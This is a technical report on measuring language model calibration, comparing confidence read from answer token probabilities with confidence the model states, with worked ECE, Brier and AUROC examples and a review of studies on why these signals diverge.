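# Token Probabilities and Stated Confidence as Measures of Language Model Calibration

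## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often they are right. For example, if a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on about 70% of them, those forecasts are well calibrated (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). The same standard applies to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. With a confidence score that tracks the chance of error, users can double-check doubtful answers, and software can pass them to a person.

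*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that if two models are both right 90% of the time but only one gives low confidence to its errors, that one is more useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Calibration is hard to measure partly because a language model has no single built-in measure of how likely its answer is to be right. This report uses the term "confidence channels" for the different ways of obtaining such a number. Different channels can give different numbers for the same answer.

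### From next-token probabilities to answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the program instead samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, its answers to the same question can vary between runs.

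Temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the more likely token has probability 0.88 at $T=1$, 0.69 at $T=2.5$ and 0.98 at $T=0.5$.

Tuning changes what a language model's probabilities represent. In pretraining, developers fit the network to a very large body of text with a loss (cross-entropy) that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. They then train most models in everyday use further, to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts* that supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to examples of helpful responses, while reward-based tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores individual outputs. The reward is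 highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring response, and only an added penalty for moving away from the pretrained model counteracts this. Probabilities therefore tend to concentrate on one answer, whether or not it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage and reports that the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimization, a method that trains on human preferences. Supervised tuning can also cause problems. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) treats it as a cause of miscalibration in its own right, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that tuned models sample less faithfully from a target distribution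 than their base models do, even in a Mistral model with no RLHF stage.

### The confidence channels

*Answer probability* is confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole string is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.36 by the product and 0.71 by the geometric mean, and nothing about the answer has changed between the two figures. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean and obtain it by forced decoding: they feed the model some text followed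 by a fixed answer and record the probability of each answer token. The text placed before the answer is the scoring context, and the answer probability depends on it.

*Sampling agreement* measures confidence without token probabilities. The researcher asks the same question several times and takes the share of samples that give the same answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten samples per question, partly because many commercial models did not expose token probabilities. They used another language model to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing, and returned the most common answer. With ten samples, confidence can only change in steps of 0.1, but drawing twenty from GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration.

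To obtain *P(True)*, the researcher shows the model a finished answer and asks whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a prompt containing the question, a proposed answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model gives to the option for True, so it is still a token probability, but the token labels the answer true or false instead of being part of it.

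*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes to say how sure it is. Kim and Kang, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues, had the model give its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess was right. Tian and colleagues also tried a fixed list of phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people.

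A *hedge* is an expression of uncertainty in the wording of an answer, such as "probably" or "I think". Models can hedge without being asked, and a hedge is often the only sign of doubt that a user sees. Because a hedge doesn't include a number, anyone who wants to measure its calibration must first decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

Terminology varies. Many papers call stated confidence "verbalized confidence", and sampling agreement is often called "consistency-based confidence". *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the term "indirect logit" for a close relative of P(True).

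### Producing an answer and being right

Answer probability and sampling agreement measure how likely the model is to produce an answer. P(True), stated confidence and, more roughly, hedges estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. These two likelihoods are easy to confuse because both are probabilities attached to the same answer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model asked who was the first president of the United States gives probability 0.50 to "George Washington", 0.42 to "Washington" and 0.08 to "John Adams". It puts 92% of its probability on correct answers, but that probability is split between two phrasings, so the answer probability of "George Washington" alone makes the model look undecided. If asked whether "George Washington" is correct, the same model might well give 0.97 to True, and it might do the same for "Washington". These two probabilities can add up to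 more than one because both answers can be correct, whereas the answer probabilities can't because the model produces only one answer per run.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave the problem its name. Their example is "computer" and "PC", two strings for one concept that compete for a finite amount of probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts a number on it. For a set of answer choices $\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ contains a choice $\ell$ and all its synonyms, the competition is

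$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal{L}, x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

If the choices in the example are "George Washington" and "John Adams", this is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42, all of which is lost to the shorter name.

The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of every phrasing of an answer, which is roughly what Tian and colleagues did when they grouped samples by meaning. This works for short answers, but Lin and colleagues caution that a complex claim has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary. Wagner and Abend ask how to count a string like "probably heads" in a tally of coin tosses. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model lettered options and had it answer with a letter, so each option was a single token with no rival phrasings.

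Even if every phrasing of an answer is counted, the probability that a model produces the answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To maximize accuracy, a model predicting the next toss should always answer "heads", so it produces that answer with probability 1 but is right with probability 0.6. The probability of producing an answer can also be lower than the probability that it is correct. One of Lin and colleagues' arithmetic questions asked for any prime number below 208. There are 46 of them, so a model that spread its probability evenly over the correct answers would give each about 2%, although every one is certain to be right.

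Wagner and Abend therefore consider the usual complaint about overconfident tuned models a category error, since the two probabilities were never supposed to match. They prefer to have the model report a probability as part of its output. If they mean that answer probability can never serve as confidence, they go too far, because there is a good argument for using it with base models. If a pretrained model routinely gave too much probability to its favoured answers, shrinking those probabilities a little would lower its training loss, and training should have found that improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument precise by multiplying every probability above a threshold by a factor $s$ and renormalising. The slope of the loss at $s=1$ has the same size as the calibration error at that threshold, so the error is small near a local optimum, where the slope is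 small.

The guarantee covers only one threshold, and it no longer holds once tuning replaces the loss. It also concerns agreement with the training text, which can describe the world wrongly. Wagner and Abend, for example, mention a finding that language models tend to call bananas green. Still, the largest pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. Researchers therefore need to check, for each model and question format, whether an answer's probability can be used as the probability that the answer is correct.

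### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a classifier, and the definition carries over to any channel:

$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration applies to a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It is also separate from accuracy, so a model that is right 40% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated.

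Checking calibration requires a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. The label may come from matching the answer against a reference, or from a second model that judges whether the two are equivalent. Kim and Kang add that the confidence and the label must both refer to the answer the model gave. This rule is easy to break, for example by using the token probability of the reference answer as the confidence.

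Confidence can take any value and few answers will share exactly 0.83, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence in that bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidences above it.

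### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by how many answers fall in each bin. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the mean confidence there. Zero is perfect. The table works this out for ten invented answers, six of them correct, in five bins of equal width.

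| Confidence bin | Answers (✓ correct, ✗ wrong) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 ✓, 0.94 ✓, 0.90 ✗, 0.88 ✓ | 0.925 | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.070 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75 ✓, 0.70 ✓, 0.65 ✗ | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.55 ✗, 0.45 ✓ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 ✗ | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 0.0–0.2 | none | – | – | – | 0.000 |

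The last column sums to an ECE of 0.11. No bin has accuracy above its mean confidence, so the model is overconfident by 11 percentage points on average. Papers calculate ECE in different ways. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues define the gap within a bin as a squared error. The choice of bins alone can change the result.

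The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The squared differences for the ten answers, from highest confidence to lowest, are 0.0004, 0.0036, 0.81, 0.0144, 0.0625, 0.09, 0.4225, 0.3025, 0.3025 and 0.09. They sum to about 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. The one wrong answer with confidence 0.90 accounts for nearly two fifths of the sum. A lower score is better, and reporting 0.5 for every answer would score 0.25.

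The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest at $p=q$. The score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

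AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only that separation, called discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct one has higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence would leave it at 0.75, while the ECE would rise from 0.11 to 0.275. Tian and colleagues use AUC for a different measure, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.

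Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidences after training. It divides the logits by a single temperature $T$, fitted on held-out questions with known answers, which changes the confidences but not the top-ranked answer. When a model writes its confidence as a percentage, there are no logits to divide, so Tian and colleagues raised the stated probabilities to a fitted power and rescaled them. For softmax probabilities, this is equivalent to temperature scaling with the power equal to $1/T$.

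## Stated confidence against answer probabilities in tuned models

Tuning can make a model's answer probabilities less reliable, so one alternative is to ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes. In an often-cited 2023 paper, Tian and colleagues reported that these stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the answer probabilities. Other studies have since found the opposite, largely because the studies compared different things.

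### The 2023 result

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only one with public weights. They asked 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They had GPT-4 grade the TriviaQA answers and GPT-3.5 grade the rest, because exact string matching would have marked many correct answers wrong.

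Their simplest prompt asked for one best guess and the probability that it was correct, in a single reply. They compared this stated probability with "label probability", the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the ECE of each, with label probability first.

| Model (2023) | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
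| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

The stated percentage has the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but the gain varies a lot. GPT-4's ECE fell by more than two thirds on TriviaQA and by only 8% on SciQ. Tian and colleagues mention reductions of about 50% in their abstract, but with one guess the ECE halved only on TriviaQA, and only for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. The larger reductions elsewhere came from other prompts, which asked either for several guesses or for a phrase such as "Likely" that the researchers converted to a probability using held-out questions. The gain also depended on asking for the answer and the percentage together. When GPT-3.5 gave its percentage in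 a separate turn after its answer, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, which is worse than with sampling.

Temperature scaling strengthens the case for stated confidence. After Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature on a fifth of the questions, the one-guess percentage had the lower ECE in all 15 comparisons. On SciQ, scaling cut the ECE of Claude 2's stated percentages from 0.204 to 0.054, but that of its label probability only from 0.181 to 0.176. This is probably because ten matching samples give a confidence of 1.0, which scaling leaves unchanged, since 1.0 raised to any power is still 1.0.

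The Brier scores are less favourable to stated confidence, which scored worse than answer probabilities on TriviaQA in four of the five models, even after scaling. This is why the gains for Llama-2 look inconsistent. Its ECE fell on all three question sets, but its scaled Brier score on TriviaQA rose from 0.156 to 0.186.

### Sampled probabilities are not logits

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with what this report calls sampling agreement. They read no token probabilities from any of the five models. Their result is often described, however, as showing that stated confidence beats logits. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), for example, cites it as showing an advantage over "logit-based methods". Tian and colleagues invite this reading by calling the sampled values "log probabilities" in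 a caption.

Tian and colleagues grouped samples by meaning, so an answer's share of the samples can be well above the token probability of any single phrasing. For the Claude models, they kept the provider's default top-p of 0.7, which restricts each step to the most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. This cuts off unlikely answers, so samples agree more often than they would under the model's full distribution, which may make Claude's label probabilities look more overconfident.

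The two methods also did not always score the same answer. Label probability scored the most common of ten sampled answers, while the stated percentage scored the guess the model wrote with it. If the two answers differ, their accuracy can differ too, which can change ECE.

These caveats narrow the result but don't make it wrong. It supports the claim that, on short factual questions, large commercial models from 2023 could write percentages that were better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. Tian and colleagues left reasoning tasks and long answers to later work.

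### Token probabilities against "certain" and "uncertain"

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared token probabilities with stated confidence and favoured token probabilities. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5 questions from Natural Questions, a set built from Google searches. The prompt told the model to answer in a few words and then add "certain" or "uncertain". To measure confidence from token probabilities, they averaged the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens, so lower scores mean more confidence. This average is the negative log of the tokens' geometric mean probability, so a geometric mean of 0.71 gives a score of about 0.34.

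To compare a continuous score with a one-word verdict, the researchers picked a cutoff and treated every answer that scored below it as "certain". They chose the cutoff that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. Alignment is the share of questions on which the verdict was "certain" and the answer was correct, or the verdict was "uncertain" and the answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Alignment, stated | Alignment, token | Alignment if always "uncertain" |
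|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.299 | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 (instruct) | 0.402 | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5 (chat) | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.577 |

The last column, which is not from Ni and colleagues, is one minus the accuracy. This is the score a program would get by labelling every answer "uncertain". For Llama-2 it is 0.704, only two points below the score with the tuned cutoff. The token channel scored two to ten points above this baseline, while the stated verdicts scored below it for every model, mostly because the models wrote "certain" after wrong answers. Llama-2 did so on 53% of all questions.

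Comparing the scores with a constant answer also helps in interpreting their second experiment, in which Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the parents of celebrities ("Who is A's mother?") and then reversed the questions ("Name a child of B"). The reversed facts are rarer in training text, and the chat version's accuracy fell from 58% to 13%. Its token alignment rose from 0.767 to 0.882, and Ni and colleagues conclude that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better on unfamiliar questions. But always answering "uncertain" would score 0.868 on the reversed questions, while the best constant answer on the original ones would score only 0.578, so the token scores improved on a constant answer far more on the familiar questions.

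The comparison is also uneven because the cutoff for token probabilities was fitted on labelled questions from the same source, and the best cutoff varied a lot between datasets. The stated verdicts needed no fitting. Ni and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for token probabilities when someone has labelled data from the right domain and needs a yes-or-no decision. It doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because a model that can only write "certain" or "uncertain" gives no stated probability to check for calibration.

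### Rating every option on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the most striking results against stated confidence. They tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all with public weights, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They first read the probability of each answer letter. Then they placed each option in turn into the conversation as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured this confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a seven-step word scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the ECE of the tuned models in their normal chat format.

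| Model | Answer letter | P(True) | Stated percentage | Word scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.513 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.654 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.713 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.456 |

Stated percentages did worse than letter probabilities in all six models, often by a factor of three or more. However, Tian and colleagues' models rated only the answer they had chosen, whereas here three of every four answers that a model rated were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them. If a model wrote 90% for every option, its ECE would be 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, close to what several of these models scored. Letter probabilities must sum to 100%, but four separately stated percentages need not. For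 answers presented as the model's own, the four confidences summed to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. The high ECE mostly reflects the models' readiness to endorse whatever answer is already in the conversation.

The letter column may not cover the same answers either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as scoring all four options, but one of their Brier scores is too high for that. Gemma 3 4B picked the right letter on 58% of questions and had a Brier score of 0.416. If all four options counted, a question could score at most 0.5 when the model picked the wrong letter and 0.25 when it picked the right one, so the overall score could not exceed about 0.35. The letter figures probably cover only the chosen answer.

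The same study allows a cleaner comparison between P(True) and the stated percentage, because both rate the same four options in the same conversation. P(True) had the lower ECE in all six models. So when a model judges an answer that someone else supplied, the probability it gives to "True" seems a safer measure of its confidence than the percentage it states. This conclusion does not extend to answers the model chose itself.

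### Newer comparisons

Kim and Kang avoid several of these problems by holding each answer, its stated percentage and its correctness label fixed while they vary how they read the token probability. They used Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt on four question sets and five open tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. On average, the stated percentages had an ECE of 0.433, while the token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.30 in each of three scoring contexts. Tian and colleagues found the opposite in 2023 with the same prompt, but they tested much larger models and compared stated percentages with samples instead of token probabilities. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the scoring context changed whether the stated percentages or the token probabilities had the lower ECE.

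In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. The model made 554 placement decisions from images and got 53% right. Its token probabilities averaged 0.97 and had an ECE of 0.442, against 0.152 for the confidence it stated when asked. But the two ranked right and wrong decisions almost equally well (AUROC 0.644 and 0.648). Dividing the logits by a temperature of 16.5 lowered the token ECE to 0.157, close to that of stated confidence, which needed no fitting.

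Stated confidence can also be the measure that needs calibrating. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence classes and 0.03 to 0.11 for token-based confidence in versions of Gemma, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen. However, the token-based scores had already been calibrated and the stated ones had not. After a similar correction on separate questions, the stated scores had an ECE of at most 0.032.

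Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence was much better calibrated than token probability on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, apparently in their base versions. The token probability of the predicted answer had an ECE of 68 to 75 percentage points, compared with 15 to 36 for the stated percentage. They asked for the percentage before the model attempted the problem and compared it with how often 50 attempts succeeded, so it was a forecast about the question rather than a judgement of one finished answer.

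*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that stated confidence can fail badly in a small tuned model. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance, while a score computed from the probabilities at the first answer token reached 0.701. Rescaling the stated confidence with a temperature could not fix this, because the model writes nearly the same number every time.

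There is little evidence on the largest current models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, but it covers only stated confidence and leaves the comparison with token probabilities to future work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, but only to check whether it gave more confidence to its own answers than to a user's. Some of the studies suggest that larger models state better percentages, and *ConfidenceBench* finds that scale generally helps. But Llama 3.1 70B did poorly on the four-option task, and Qwen3 30B's stated percentages had a slightly higher ECE on it than Qwen3 4B's, so size alone is a poor guide to which measure to trust.

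### Why the channels diverge

One explanation is that tuning inflates answer probabilities without necessarily raising the percentage a model writes as separate text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) supports the claim about inflation. Across five model families and four multiple-choice sets, many tuned models put almost all their probability on one option for nearly every question, with Mistral models as the main exception. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same models and found that tuning raised the ECE of letter probabilities by about 13 points and the chat format added almost 3 more. They cite earlier work on two possible causes: reward models that score confident responses highly even when they are wrong, and preference training that suppresses other answers that might be correct.

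The second half has weaker support. In the same experiments, tuning also made stated percentages worse, raising their average ECE on the four-option task from 0.393 to 0.608. Base models' letter probabilities were already much better calibrated than their stated percentages. Concentrated probability can explain why GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 0.97 at 53% accuracy, but not why some models write sensible percentages and others write 95% every time.

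Another explanation is that a model computes stated confidence separately from the probabilities that produce its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They examined whether the model works out its confidence while it processes the answer or only when asked for it. At every token, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers called an activation. The researchers looked at the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the final request for a rating.

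They first computed the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference at the line break moved the stated confidence up or down accordingly, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same intervention just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35, as if the information had moved there from the line break. Steering at the point where the model starts its answer had no effect. When they copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Restoring this one activation after scrambling the answer brought back only part of the original confidence, so the information probably also reaches the rating by other routes.

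Kumaran and colleagues also found that the stored activations explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token log probabilities did not. They relate this to two accounts of confidence from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence is read directly from the signal that chose the answer. In a second-order account, a further step evaluates the choice, so confidence can be low even when the first signal strongly favoured the answer. Their evidence favours a second-order account, which helps explain why stated confidence and token probabilities often disagree about individual questions. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 between the two measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a correlation of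 0.086 between stated confidence in five Qwen2.5 models and sampling agreement and internal signals combined.

Miao and Ungar argue that a separate computation of confidence is often worse than the answer probabilities. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from activations, on Qwen2.5-7B. One probe predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it stated. Both worked fairly well (test R² of 0.55 and 0.85), but the directions they used were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). On this view, the network contains information about its likely accuracy that is mostly not reflected in the percentage it writes. Cacioli calls this a readout failure. In his tests, probes on Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.837, far above that of the stated confidence.

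There are a few reasons for caution. A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. But Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces and found them nearly as far apart as random ones. A probe also learns from correctness labels, which the model doesn't have when it writes a percentage, and it may respond to the question more than to any self-assessment by the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's samples would disagree. On factual questions, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did about as well as early-layer probes in 9 of 11 cases.

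The two accounts of stated confidence are at least partly compatible. Kumaran and colleagues show that the stated number contains information beyond the token probabilities, but that information isn't necessarily accurate. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model answered, while Kumaran and colleagues asked once an answer was in the model's context, so they may have measured different computations. Miao and Ungar's remedy is the best evidence that the gap comes partly from how the model converts internal information into a stated percentage. They used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question, then adjusted the activations to move the model's stated percentage toward it. On MATH this cut the ECE to between 3 and 11 percentage points. The method needed labelled questions, access to the weights and a separate pass for the rating, and they have only shown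 it on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

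## Reading confidence from answer token probabilities

Answer probability takes little extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes token probabilities as it generates text. Combining those probabilities into one score for an answer is harder. The researcher has to find the tokens that make up the answer, decide what text comes before them, combine their probabilities and, if the question lists options, rescale over those options. Any of these choices can change the score, even if the answer stays the same.

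### Finding the answer tokens

Chat models often wrap the answer in a sentence. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. They call "Hartford" the exact answer token because it alone determines whether the reply is correct. They had a second language model copy the answer out of the reply. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) covers the next step, matching the extracted string to the tokens the model generated.

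Averaging over the whole reply dilutes the confidence score with words outside the answer, such as "The capital of". On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues scored replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct by their lowest token logit. The score separated right from wrong replies with an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole reply and 0.75 over the exact answer tokens. Using only the answer tokens also raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71 on maths questions, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns.

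Even a single-letter answer can match more than one token. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" and "D" with a leading space are different tokens, so the score depends on whether the prompt ends in "Answer:" or "Answer: " with a space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares scoring the letter alone with scoring the letter and its leading space as one token, for 15 models on MMLU. Including the space cut the ECE from 0.074 to 0.017 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and from 0.026 to 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy also rose, by up to 11 points on another benchmark. The paper recommends including the space. For tuned models, the evidence for this is more about accuracy than calibration, since the ECE of the four models labelled as instruction-tuned changed by less than 0.01, and for Llama 3.1 70B it got worse.

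### Combining the probabilities

The scoring context matters most, and Kim and Kang's experiment below measures its effect. Once the context is fixed, the researcher must reduce several token probabilities to one score. For example, a model might name Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* in three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The table compares the product and the geometric mean, both defined earlier, with three other rules.

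| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$ | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$ | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | $(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)/n$ | 0.73 |
| Minimum | $\min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ | 0.50 |
| First token | $p_1$ | 0.90 |

A program that accepts every answer scoring above 0.7 would accept this one if it used the first-token score or either mean, and reject it if it used the product or the minimum. The first-token score is the probability that the answer begins with that token, so it ignores the model's uncertainty about the second token. Unlike the product, neither mean is the probability of any event.

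An answer's token probabilities are usually combined by taking their geometric mean. APIs return log probabilities, so *I-CALM* (2026) computes the mean in the equivalent form $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t\right)$ over the tokens of the final answer. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, argues that only the geometric mean keeps scores comparable across answers of different lengths. But even the geometric mean doesn't always do so, because once a model has begun a long name, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain. If the first token of a five-token name has probability 0.4 and the other four have 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.83, although the model had a 0.6 probability of starting with a different token. A one-token answer whose token also had probability 0.4 would score 0.4.

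The best rule also depends on how the score will be used, because a score can rank answers well and still be a poor probability. In the same study, taking the minimum token probability made ordinary language models underconfident, with an ECE of up to 0.567. But Orgad and colleagues found that the minimum was the best of the simple logit rules at distinguishing right replies from wrong ones.

The rule for combining token probabilities sometimes makes little difference. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of maths problems, and the arithmetic and geometric means of the answer token probabilities never differed by more than 0.007 in ECE. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which made the answer token probabilities so close to 1 that both means were overconfident.

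### Normalising over options

For a question with lettered options, researchers usually read the probability of each letter at one position and divide by their total:

$$c_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

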